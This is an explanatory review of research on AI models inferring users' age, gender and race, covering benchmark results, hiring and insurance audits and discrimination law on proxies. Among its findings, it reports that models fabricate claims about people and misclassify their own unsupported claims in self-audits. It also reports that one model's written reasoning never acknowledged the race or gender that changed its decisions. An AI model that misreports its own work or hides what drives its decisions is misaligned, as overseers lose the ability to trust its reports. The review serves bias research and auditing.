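For research on which brands chatbots recommend, Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026), in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to expand short descriptions into 1,031,732 buyer profiles. Their prompt asked for varied demographics, and every profile included an age and a gender. In 112,850 profiles, or 10.9%, the age was below 13. The searches attached to these profiles, such as "best stacking blocks for 1 year old", suggest that the buyer was a parent and that the model had entered the child's age. The researchers replaced most of these ages with an estimate of the caregiver's age. A company that used the original ages to target advertising would direct these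 ads at children instead of their caregivers.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) asked 12 models to write character profiles without mentioning gender. Each request specified only a motto, a personality trait or an occupation, and Pikuliak worked out the character's gender from the pronouns. The models mostly wrote about women. When the request named an occupation, the character's gender strongly tended to follow the stereotype for that job. This is closer to unprompted attribution than a task with a gender field, although character profiles in English normally use "he" or "she".

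Another approach is to look for a default in text that states no traits. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five small models write one character's reply to another in 100 social situations, first with no demographic details and then with labels such as "old" or "Hispanic" on both characters. They took the labels that changed the reply least as the model's default. For the speaking character, the default was middle-aged in four of the five models and Caucasian in three. It was male in two models and female in two, which gives little support to Tan and Lee's description of the default speaker as male.

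A simpler explanation for the middle-aged default is also possible. Writers seldom mention that someone is middle-aged, so the label gives a model little information. Adding it could leave the reply almost unchanged even if the model had inferred no particular age.

### Unsupported claims about a user

A model can give an invented customer any age without being wrong, but it can be wrong about a real customer's age. MirageBench, Sun and colleagues' test of over-inference, has 150 fictional users, each with a hidden profile of 15 attributes. The model sees three facts about a user, for example that the user is a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel.

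Each of the 12 models did six tasks for every user. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then found 143,616 claims about the users, or about 13 per answer, and put each claim in one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Repeats what the user revealed | Enjoys rock climbing, for a user who said the climbing was amazing |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step from the facts | Might be a night owl, for a user watching anime at 4am |
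| Stereotype | Relies on a group or occupation instead of evidence about the person | Has a modern, functional apartment, for a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | Wants a partner who loves adventure, for a user who mentioned climbing and a cat |

Over-inference is the sum of the last two categories. It ranged from 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B and varied more between tasks than between models.

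| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's apartment | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

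The letter of recommendation is the most relevant of these to business writing. Such letters usually praise specific achievements, so the models invented some, including "exceptional leadership" and mentoring junior colleagues. The models relied less on stereotypes for the letter than for the apartment, where the user's job was almost the only clue.

The judge's categories look reasonably reliable. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. But the scoring rule is strict. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user is planning a trip counts as fabricated, because none of the three facts is about a trip. The rates therefore include some claims that were almost unavoidable given the request.

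Sun and colleagues did not sort the claims by subject, so there is no figure for how many concern age, gender or race. The "stereotype" category can't provide one, because it describes a claim's basis, not its subject. The modern apartment is a stereotype about furniture, for example, and a "she" based on nothing would count as fabricated. The demographic share is probably small, because most of the answers address the user as "you" or speak in the user's own voice, and English does not mark gender in either case. Only the letter of recommendation would normally need "he" or "she". A benchmark of customer records could give quite a different result.

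One comparison suggests that assumptions about groups contribute to over-inference. A third of the users fit the stereotype of their occupation, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third defied it, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Over-inference was 44.8% for the first group and 37.0% for the second, and all 12 models over-inferred more for the first group. If this carries over to sales leads, an agent would add the most unsupported detail about customers who most closely fit a stereotype.

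### Can a model report its own assumptions?

After each task, the model sorted the claims in its own answer into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge's rate for it was the highest, at 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's rate of 43.1%. The inverse relation between self-reported and judged rates may be due to chance, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the models apply different standards, with some classing nearly everything they wrote as reasonable.

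Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one answer with more over-inference than that model's median and one with less, the self-audit would identify the worse answer 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A deployer could reasonably use an agent's self-audit to decide which of its emails to check first, but not to decide which vendor's agent makes fewer assumptions.

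### Assumptions that stay in memory

Many agents keep notes about customers between sessions, and an assumption recorded there can outlast the conversation that produced it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which each model updated a structured memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. The memory had a field labelled "demographics", as well as fields for preferences and personality.

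GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. On average it dropped 0.4% of its entries from one round to the next. In the second round it recorded that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and it kept the entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. GPT-5.4 nano replaced most of its notes every round and finished with 15 attributes.

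The pilot covered only two users. The models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so much of the growth may reflect that instruction. The differences between models are more informative because all the models had the same instruction. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the entries were demographic.

### What happens when the prompt asks for a guess?

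DAIQ is the most direct measurement of demographic guessing. Panda and colleagues told 18 models to guess who had written a neutral question. The questions come from six fields, including finance, healthcare and travel, and a typical one is how to improve a credit score.

The prompt tells the model to look for clues about the writer and then choose between male and female, White and Black, low and high income, urban and rural, and low and high education. It does not offer "unknown", although a model can still give that answer, and it does not cover age. The response rate is the share of questions for which the model picks one of the two options. A model that picked male or female for 53 of the 212 questions would have a response rate of 25% for gender.

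Besides the near-total rates for some commercial models, Panda and colleagues found that most models guessed education, income and location more readily than gender or race. Qwen2.5 72B assigned an education level for over 95% of the questions but seldom a gender or race. Training that only discourages models from naming protected traits could leave in place assumptions about social class, which can act as proxies for those traits.

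The models usually guessed that the writer was White, urban, well-off and well-educated, and most models guessed male more often than female. They often justified "male" by saying little more than that it was a neutral assumption, but for "female" they tended to cite an interest in caring, planning or communication.

How often a model guesses a demographic trait when asked is a poor measure of how often it will state one unprompted, partly because the wording of the question has a large effect. A version of the prompt that allowed "Unknown" as an answer and warned against stereotypes eliminated most of the guesses about gender and race.

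A direct question can also make a model more careful than it would be in ordinary work. When Sun and colleagues asked their models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. That is much lower than the 35% to 49% over-inference in the tasks, though "incorrect" is a more lenient standard than "unsupported". GPT-5 almost always declined to guess in DAIQ, yet its successor, GPT-5.5, made unsupported claims 38.5% of the time in MirageBench. Declining to guess in a test like DAIQ is therefore weak evidence of restraint elsewhere, although the MirageBench claims covered many subjects and don't show that GPT-5.5 volunteers gender or race.

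The default gender also depends on the task. DAIQ and GenderBench both tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it guessed who had written a question in DAIQ, it chose male far more often than female. When it wrote character profiles for GenderBench, it was one of the 12 models that Pikuliak found mostly invented women. A deployer who learned from DAIQ that a model "defaults to male" could easily be wrong about which gender it would put in a buyer profile.

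### Which features of a task raise the rate?

The best evidence is that models over-infer more when the task calls for **imaginative output**. They over-inferred about twice as much when describing an apartment as when choosing a gift, and every model did worst on describing the apartment and writing a letter of recommendation. The measure covers all unsupported claims, so it is only a conjecture that demographic claims follow the same pattern. Length may explain part of the difference, since longer answers tended to contain a higher proportion of over-inference.

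A blank demographic field probably has a large effect on whether a model states a trait, but none of these studies isolated that effect. The persona experiments always required the model to fill in the fields. The two versions of the DAIQ prompt come closest to a comparison, but the second version both allowed "Unknown" and warned against stereotypes, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. A cleaner test would give a model the same customers with a required gender field, an optional one, and no gender field.

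The effect of **sparse evidence** is conjecture. MirageBench gave every model three facts about every user, so it can't show whether ten facts would have produced fewer unsupported claims. More evidence might even make models state demographic traits more often. Hundreds of purchases give a model more clues to a customer's gender than three do, so it could write "she" with more confidence and better grounds, even though the task still wouldn't call for it.

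The two-user pilot shows that some models accumulate inferences in **memory carried forward** and rarely remove them. It is unknown whether they treat a guessed age or gender the same way. They are probably no more careful with an entry under "demographics" than with one under "preferences", but that also needs to be measured.

### Tool-using agents

None of these studies gave a model tools, so none directly measured how often an agent creates a gender column, sets an age range for a campaign or writes a customer's supposed race in a note. The coding experiment by Bui and colleagues comes closest, but its data already included the sensitive attributes.

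With the 200 sales leads, the agent will probably assume a trait most often in cases like the letter to Andrea Rossi, where it writes "Ms", because this closely resembles the assumptions in the meeting summaries. "Sarah, 34" is almost as likely if the agent writes a buyer profile. The age range in the campaign settings is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the agent treats an empty field as something to complete and whether the advertising platform accepts a blank.

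Models are less likely to state a person's race than their gender, because neither English grammar nor the conventions of a sales letter call for race. The gender column has the least support of all, because ranking scripts don't customarily include gender.

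## When does an unstated inference change the decision?

An unstated inference doesn't appear in the model's output, so researchers look for it with paired tests, which change a demographic cue and compare the decisions. In hiring, the most studied task, the change often shifts decisions by a few percentage points, sometimes in favour of women and Black applicants and sometimes against women and ethnic minorities. It is much harder to tell whether the model inferred anyone's gender or race, though one experiment with college names comes close to showing that it did.

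### What a changed name can show

Even if the furniture company finds that the agent reliably ranks Fatima below Claire, the agent may not be reacting to Fatima's ethnicity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. It can also suggest a region, and some names are more familiar to a model than others. The number of pieces a model splits a name into can affect the result as well.

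A gap in a paired test shows that the cue affected the decision. It takes more evidence to show that this happened because the model inferred the person's ethnicity or gender from the cue. That explanation becomes more likely if several unrelated cues to the same trait produce the same gap, or if there is no gap for people whose group the model can't identify. The most direct check is to suppress the model's internal estimate of the trait and see whether the gap closes.

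Many experiments tell the model the person's trait, for instance in a field labelled "gender". These experiments show whether the model will use the trait, but they don't test whether an unstated inference changes the decision, because the model has nothing to infer.

### Interview decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate.

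The instruction seemed to work when the prompt contained little else. In four open models, interview rates for Black and White names differed by less than two percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study was about 12 points when averaged over the four wordings of the instruction, and gaps reached 15 points with some individual wordings. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

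Meta's page contains phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks deleted these phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the racial gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A deployer could easily make either change for reasons unrelated to fairness.

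The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in it, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning mode, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, and the model acknowledged neither in its reasoning for any of them.

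### The college experiment

So far, the names could have affected the decisions through any of their associations. Karvonen and Marks then removed the names and added a line to each résumé listing active membership of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly White. Four open models, when given details about Meta, favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

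A college also indicates prestige and region, so the college gap is still only a cue effect. The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the direction in each model's activations that best separates Black people from White people. When they held the activations at a neutral point along that direction, most of the college gap disappeared. Editing activations this way is also a possible remedy for bias.

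The direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges, yet removing it closed a gap that the colleges had caused. The simplest explanation is that the models inferred race from the college and this inference affected the decision. The result doesn't prove this, because a direction learned mainly from names could also contain class or anything else the names and colleges share. It also covers only open models. Still, it tests inference much better than a name swap alone, and it addresses a gap in the work on internal estimates of gender, where An and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's estimate and its biased predictions.

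### Salary estimates

When language models estimate salaries, they give men higher estimates. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

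But the two versions differed in more than the name. One candidate appears as "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", in one version, and as "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead", in the other. A model might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager.

The researchers therefore varied the name line and the wording separately in 300 of the résumés, giving some women the male-coded wording and some men the female-coded wording. A male name line alone, with its title and pronouns, raised the estimate in three of the four models playing the ordinary recruiter, by 1.2% to 1.5%. When the models played the senior expert, it did so only in Llama, by 2%. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted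 for roughly a third to three fifths of the whole gap, so a study that changed both together would have overstated the effect of gender itself. Because "Mr." and "he/him" state a gender outright, even the name line's effect shows a model using gender, not inferring it.

To check the results on race, Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each candidate's group in a sample of 504 versions. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. White and Native American versions also tended to get the lowest salaries. Part of the salary difference may therefore depend on how clearly a candidate appears to belong to a minority, rather than on which minority. The affiliations listed also differed between groups, which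 could have had a separate effect.

A 2% difference in score can change the decision for a lead near the cut-off. Suppose the agent scores the 200 leads and the scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90, so that neighbours are 0.2 points apart. The lead in 15th place has about 87 points. A 2% reduction lowers her score by 1.7 points and moves her down nearly nine places, so she no longer gets one of the 20 letters.

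### Résumés without names

Employers often remove names to prevent this sort of bias. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the details that remain. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore and added a short section to each on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The entries followed stereotypes of Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. One version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and another Mandarin and building computers.

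When asked, the 18 models easily recovered the traits, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from language. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.97 with every marker present to 0.13 with none, and adding back language alone restored it. Inferring gender depended on activities, volunteering and hobbies together.

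In a separate task, each model compared a marked résumé with the same résumé without the extra section. Chinese men did best on average and Indian candidates did worst. The gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged about 6.5 percentage points across the models. When the models scored each résumé on its own, Chinese men still scored highest, but Malay women scored lowest.

The presence of the extra section mattered more than its contents. Including it moved a model's overall win rate an average of about ten points away from an even split, and models react to many other details with no demographic meaning.

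Listing Robotics Club could signal technical ability as well as gender, so some of the preferences might reflect fitness for the job. Tan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. The groups ranked in a similar order in occupations dominated by men and in those dominated by women, and four models still chose the Chinese version most often when only the listed language differed. The second result could still reflect fitness for the job, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and a model could favor Mandarin as useful with customers even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it. The models could infer ethnicity when tested separately, but the experiment doesn't show that they did so when making hiring decisions.

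The average gap between groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points, when models had to give a short explanation before the verdict, although some models improved. In the Meta test, by contrast, written reasoning removed the gap. These results suggest that a deployer can't assume that asking for reasoning will or won't reduce the gap.

### Choosing between two people

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested 20 models on 24 kinds of decision in which they chose between a man and a woman. Half the decisions were good for the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and half were bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

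For the good outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Removing the gender field but leaving the names reduced this to 54.1%, so about two thirds of the preference for women remained with names alone. For the bad outcomes, the models chose the man only 51.3% of the time. The one bad outcome that showed a significant difference by itself was blame in relationship disputes, which the models more often assigned to the man.

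Ethnicity mattered much less. When an explicit field stated ethnicity, the models chose White candidates very slightly less often for good outcomes. This difference disappeared without the field, though the names still pointed to an ethnicity. The models probably could have inferred it, since the tests on American voter files showed that models can usually read ethnicity from names well, but any inference they made had no measurable effect on their choices.

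A candidate's position in the prompt mattered about as much as gender. In the good-outcome tests, models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. An agent that reads leads in file order could also favour those at the top, and if the file is alphabetical, that could look like a preference for certain surnames.

### Wording in the job advertisement

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) changed the job advertisement, whereas most experiments change the applicant. Six small open models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The profile stated the candidate's gender or race, and the qualifications were always the same.

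Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores relative to men's. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every man outscored every woman, the effect was 0.31. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered non-White candidates' scores by much more, 0.65 to 0.76 on the same scale. Further tests identified the stated label as the main cause, so these results provide little evidence about inference. But they show that a deployer's description of its brand or ideal customer could change how an agent treats people.

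### Mortgages and insurance claims

There is less evidence from other business tasks, and more of it comes from traits that were stated rather than inferred. In Rozado's mortgage decision, the models chose the female applicant significantly more often. Lenders normally decide on each application separately, though, and Rozado cites an earlier résumé study in which models preferred women when comparing two candidates but not when judging each one alone.

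In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 car insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage. The gender field read male, female, non-binary or "Not Specified". The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a written account of the accident. When the prompt included all the information, no model treated men and women significantly differently.

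Nine comparisons in the whole experiment were significant, seven of them from GPT-4o. Only one was between men and women. When GPT-4o saw a name but no account of the accident, it awarded men $128 more than women on average. Its largest gap, $288, favoured claimants whose gender was "Not Specified" over women.

Claimants whose gender was "Not Specified" were always called Taylor, while the men were James, the women Mary and the non-binary claimants Alex. GPT-4o's preference for the "Not Specified" group disappeared when the prompt left out the names, so it may have been a reaction to "Taylor", or to the name and the gender field together. With only one name per group, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Newer models did better: GPT-5 had one significant gap, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none.

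### Scoring call-centre staff

Companies also use language models to grade their employees. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts for Observe.AI, a vendor of call-centre software. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the answers.

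Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. These rates are averages over 13 kinds of change. Only some of the changes concerned identity, such as replacing a man's name and pronouns with a woman's. Others altered the time of the call or the employee's politeness. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts.

A flip rate also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. The rate is the same if twenty women lose a point as it is if ten lose one and ten gain one. It also includes any changes that would have happened by chance if the model had graded the same transcript again. The results are good evidence that these graders are unstable, but an employer can't use them to determine which group to worry about.

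### Help for users who write differently

A model can also treat the person giving it instructions differently. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", while the other was more direct.

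In four models, including GPT-4, replies to prompts written in the style associated with women were generally plainer, with shorter words and easier sentences. They were also less formal. The differences were clearest in emails and job applications.

The researchers then told the model to sign the document with a typical man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect on any measure, while the effect of style remained. If the models had been inferring the user's gender and writing accordingly, a name like Mary should have mattered too. But a model may not treat the name at the bottom of an email as information about the user. In a small Llama model, a classifier could identify the style from the activations with 99% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 72%.

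The simplest explanation is that the models responded to the style itself. One of the rewritten requests begins "Let's compose an email together", which invites a conversation, and the reply starts with "I'd be happy to help you". Van Koevering and Field show that simple imitation of the request doesn't account for all the differences, but the rest could have many causes besides gender. A plainer email also isn't necessarily worse. The effect could still disadvantage women if they do write this way more often, whether or not the model infers their gender.

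### Guesses that don't change the advice

In 2024, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests from users with different names. It found no overall difference in quality and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The models are now old, but the result was an early sign that there might be much less bias in ordinary chat than in tests designed to provoke it.

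An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tried something similar with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. The experimenter waited until afterwards to ask the models to guess what each user earned.

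Gemini guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second. Yet it had given them nearly the same salary advice, around $147,500 and $145,000. Claude followed the same pattern. In a separate test, users with different names asked about chest symptoms, and all 40 replies took the symptoms seriously. The models tailored their advice when a user wrote "I am a woman", but not when a user only signed with a woman's name.

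Requests about taste gave different results. A cheerful request for a book, with an emoji, led to more romance recommendations, while a blunt one led to more science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the model usually labelled the cheerful user a woman. This is consistent with the model inferring gender, although a cheerful message may also suggest a taste for cheerful books.

This was a small test, and the later guesses don't prove that the model had made them before giving its advice. But the test shows why an auditor can't conclude that a model treats people differently just because it can infer their demographics. A sales agent might rank a man and a woman equally and still send them quite different emails.

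### The results side by side

| Test | Cue | Models | Who did better | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, with company details (Karvonen and Marks) | Name | Commercial and open, 2024–25 | Black candidates and women | Up to about 12 points, averaged over four wordings of the prompt |
| Interviews, no name (Karvonen and Marks) | College | Open, 2024–25 | Candidates from Black colleges | At most 7.6 points |
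| Salary estimates (Keita and colleagues) | Name, title, pronouns and wording | Older or small, plus DeepSeek | Men | 1.0–2.8% |
| Comparing résumés, no name (Tan and colleagues) | Languages, activities, hobbies | 18 models, mostly 2025 | Chinese men best, Indian candidates worst | About 6.5 points between best and worst group |
| Good outcomes for one of two people (Rozado) | Gender field and name | 20 models, up to 2025 | Women | 56.4% to 43.6% |
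| Same, without the field (Rozado) | Name | Same | Women | 54.1% to 45.9% |
| Bad outcomes for one of two people (Rozado) | Gender field and name | Same | Women, barely | 51.3% of those picked were men |
| Recommending jobs (Kitahara and Yamaguchi) | Stated gender or race | Six small open models | Men, White candidates | 0.31 for gender, 0.65–0.76 for race, on a scale up to 1 |
| Insurance claims (Huang and colleagues) | Gender field, sometimes a name | Six models, 2024–25 | No consistent winner between men and women | Usually no gap, at most $288 |
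| Call-centre grades (Mayilvaghanan and colleagues) | 13 kinds of change, some about identity | 18 models | Unknown | 5.4–13.0% of verdicts flipped |
| Help with writing (Van Koevering and Field) | Writing style | GPT-4 and three open models | More formal replies to the direct style | No single figure |
| Help with writing (Van Koevering and Field) | Sign-off name | GPT-4 | Nobody | Virtually none |
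| Salary advice (informal forum test) | Hints about class | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | The richer user, barely | About 2% |

The sizes in the table are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the tasks by how biased they are. None of the tests gave a model tools or a job with several steps. Tan and colleagues ran the test closest to the furniture company's task. They had models score 41 versions of a résumé one at a time, then looked at which version scored highest. All the hiring results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the insurance study suggests that a newer version of a model can behave quite differently.

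### Why do the directions conflict?

One view is that models learn to favour women and minorities because developers overcorrect in the later stages of training, when they teach the models not to discriminate against these groups. According to Huang and colleagues, Johann Gaebler and co-authors audited ratings of candidates and attributed the disparities they found to this training.

The interview results fit this view well, because human employers tend to err the other way. Keita and colleagues describe a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. A model that merely copied employers would also have disfavored applicants with these names.

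But none of these experiments compared a model before and after the training in question. Rozado considers that training a possible source and also suggests an earlier one, text from the media and universities that emphasises correcting inequality. Rozado's results are hard to explain by simple favouritism. A model that favours women for promotion should also be less likely to select them for layoffs, but the models were close to neutral on layoffs and other bad outcomes.

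The instructions in the prompt could also contribute. Karvonen and Marks included a warning against discrimination in every test, and a model might overreact to it. The warning alone can't explain the gap, because the bare prompts included the same warnings and showed almost no gap. But the warning and the company details might have produced it together.

The opposing view is that old stereotypes persist. Higher salaries for men, lower scores for women in competitive jobs and the low rank of Malay and Indian candidates all look like patterns from the training text. Each result has a weakness. The salary gap came partly from the wording, the six models that reacted to job advertisements were very small, and Mandarin might have looked useful to an employer. But it seems unlikely that three such different flaws would all produce the traditional hierarchy by chance.

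Both views can be right about different tasks. Developers would train a model to be careful when deciding who gets an interview. Estimating a salary is a prediction, though, and women in comparable jobs do earn less. A model could therefore overcorrect in interview decisions and still repeat the existing pay gap in salary estimates. The forum test fits this explanation, since its models held back on money and health but tailored their book suggestions. This remains a conjecture because no experiment here tested the same models on both kinds of question with the same cues.

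Even within a single task, a demographic inference may help some groups and hurt others. Jiafu An and co-authors had five models score about 361,000 random résumés and reported that women scored higher while Black men scored lower. An auditor who compared only Black with White candidates could have missed much of the penalty for Black men, because their scores would have been averaged with those of Black women.

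The agent has to predict which of the 200 leads will buy, which is closer to estimating a salary than to granting an interview. If the conjecture is right, stereotypes about who buys office furniture are a bigger risk than overcorrection. Overcorrection could become the bigger risk if the company asked the same agent to decide which customers deserve a discount.

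## How does the law treat a proxy for a protected trait?

American courts usually treat a proxy as a neutral factor unless someone chose it as a stand-in for the trait or it matches the trait almost exactly. European and British courts don't ask whether anyone meant to discriminate, but they can demand an even closer match. The leading cases concerned a pension fund, a swimming pool and a power company. None involved a proxy that software had selected on its own, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

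Discrimination law also covers only some activities, and its coverage of ranking sales leads is limited. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and separate statutes cover credit, housing and age discrimination at work. A furniture company that ranks men below women as sales leads probably breaks none of these laws. An older federal law gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Some states also forbid businesses to discriminate among customers. EU law prohibits race and sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but prohibits age discrimination only at work. The UK's Equality Act protects adult customers from all three. The American employment cases would therefore apply directly if the agent ranked 200 job applicants, but they apply only by analogy when it ranks leads.

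### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It can occur without hostility, and even when the belief behind it is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension fund for about 2,000 women and 10,000 men. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the employer required them to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

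The employer lost even though its averages were correct. Many women would die sooner than the average man, so they would have paid extra without living longer. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" was not a good enough reason. The employer also argued that it was charging for longevity, not sex, but there was no evidence that it had considered any factor except sex. Chief Justice Burger dissented, partly on the grounds that nobody can test in advance how long an employee will live, which left sex as the only reliable guide. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Court of Justice of the European Union later took much the same line on insurance premiums, although gender does help to predict claims.

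The gender column is the easy case under *Manhart*. Suppose the agent ranking job applicants guesses each one's gender from their first name and adds points for women because women have stayed longer in the job. The company can't defend the ranking by showing that women do stay longer.

Disparate impact concerns rules that don't mention the protected trait. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the employer required a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black men in North Carolina were far less likely than White men to have finished high school, and employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs well. The lower court had found no intention to discriminate, and the company helped undereducated employees to study. The Supreme Court said that good intentions do not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups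 and don't measure ability to do the job.

One important advantage of applying *Griggs* to an agent is that the applicant doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. But *Griggs* gives the employer a defence that *Manhart* does not, because a requirement that measures ability may be lawful despite its unequal effect.

### When does a correlated factor count as the trait?

Walter Biggins was 62 when his employer fired him, apparently a few weeks before his pension would have vested. Older employees tend to have served longer, and the appeals court relied heavily on the pension when it upheld his age discrimination claim. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It held that years of service are "analytically distinct" from age, because a young employee may have spent a whole career at one firm and an older one may have just arrived.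 The legal test is whether age itself motivated the decision. An employer could still be liable if it used pension status as a proxy for age, for instance because it assumed that people near their pensions were old and slow.

The Court repeated this reasoning in *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008), where it upheld a state pension scheme that treated workers differently depending on whether they became disabled before or after they were eligible to retire based on age. An agent that marks down customers with twenty years of purchases would have a similar defence under American law. The length of the history is a fact about the customer's buying, and using it becomes an age case only if the agent, or whoever is responsible for it, did so to pick out older customers.

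Two appeals courts have treated some factors as so closely tied to a protected trait that using them is the same as using the trait. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), the Seventh Circuit gave the example of an employer who refuses to hire people with grey hair, which it considered age discrimination even though a few young people have grey hair. The Ninth Circuit adopted the idea in *Pac. Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), a case about a city ordinance that in practice kept new group homes for recovering alcoholics and drug users out of most residential areas. The court sent the disability discrimination claim back for trial. It described proxy discrimination as a form of open discrimination, in which a rule uses a neutral criterion so closely associated with a group that it amounts to a rule against the group.

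Grey hair and years of service both correlate with age, but the law treats only grey hair as equivalent to age. Neither appeals court set a numerical threshold for how closely a proxy must fit the protected trait. *Newport Beach* is also less useful for judging agents than it seems, because the residents had evidence that the city passed its ordinance to keep them out.

When the trait is gender, first names are probably closer to the grey hair example, since hardly any men are called Claire. But a ranking uses every name in the file, including names like Robin that both men and women have, and surnames and postcodes indicate race much less reliably than "Claire" indicates a woman.

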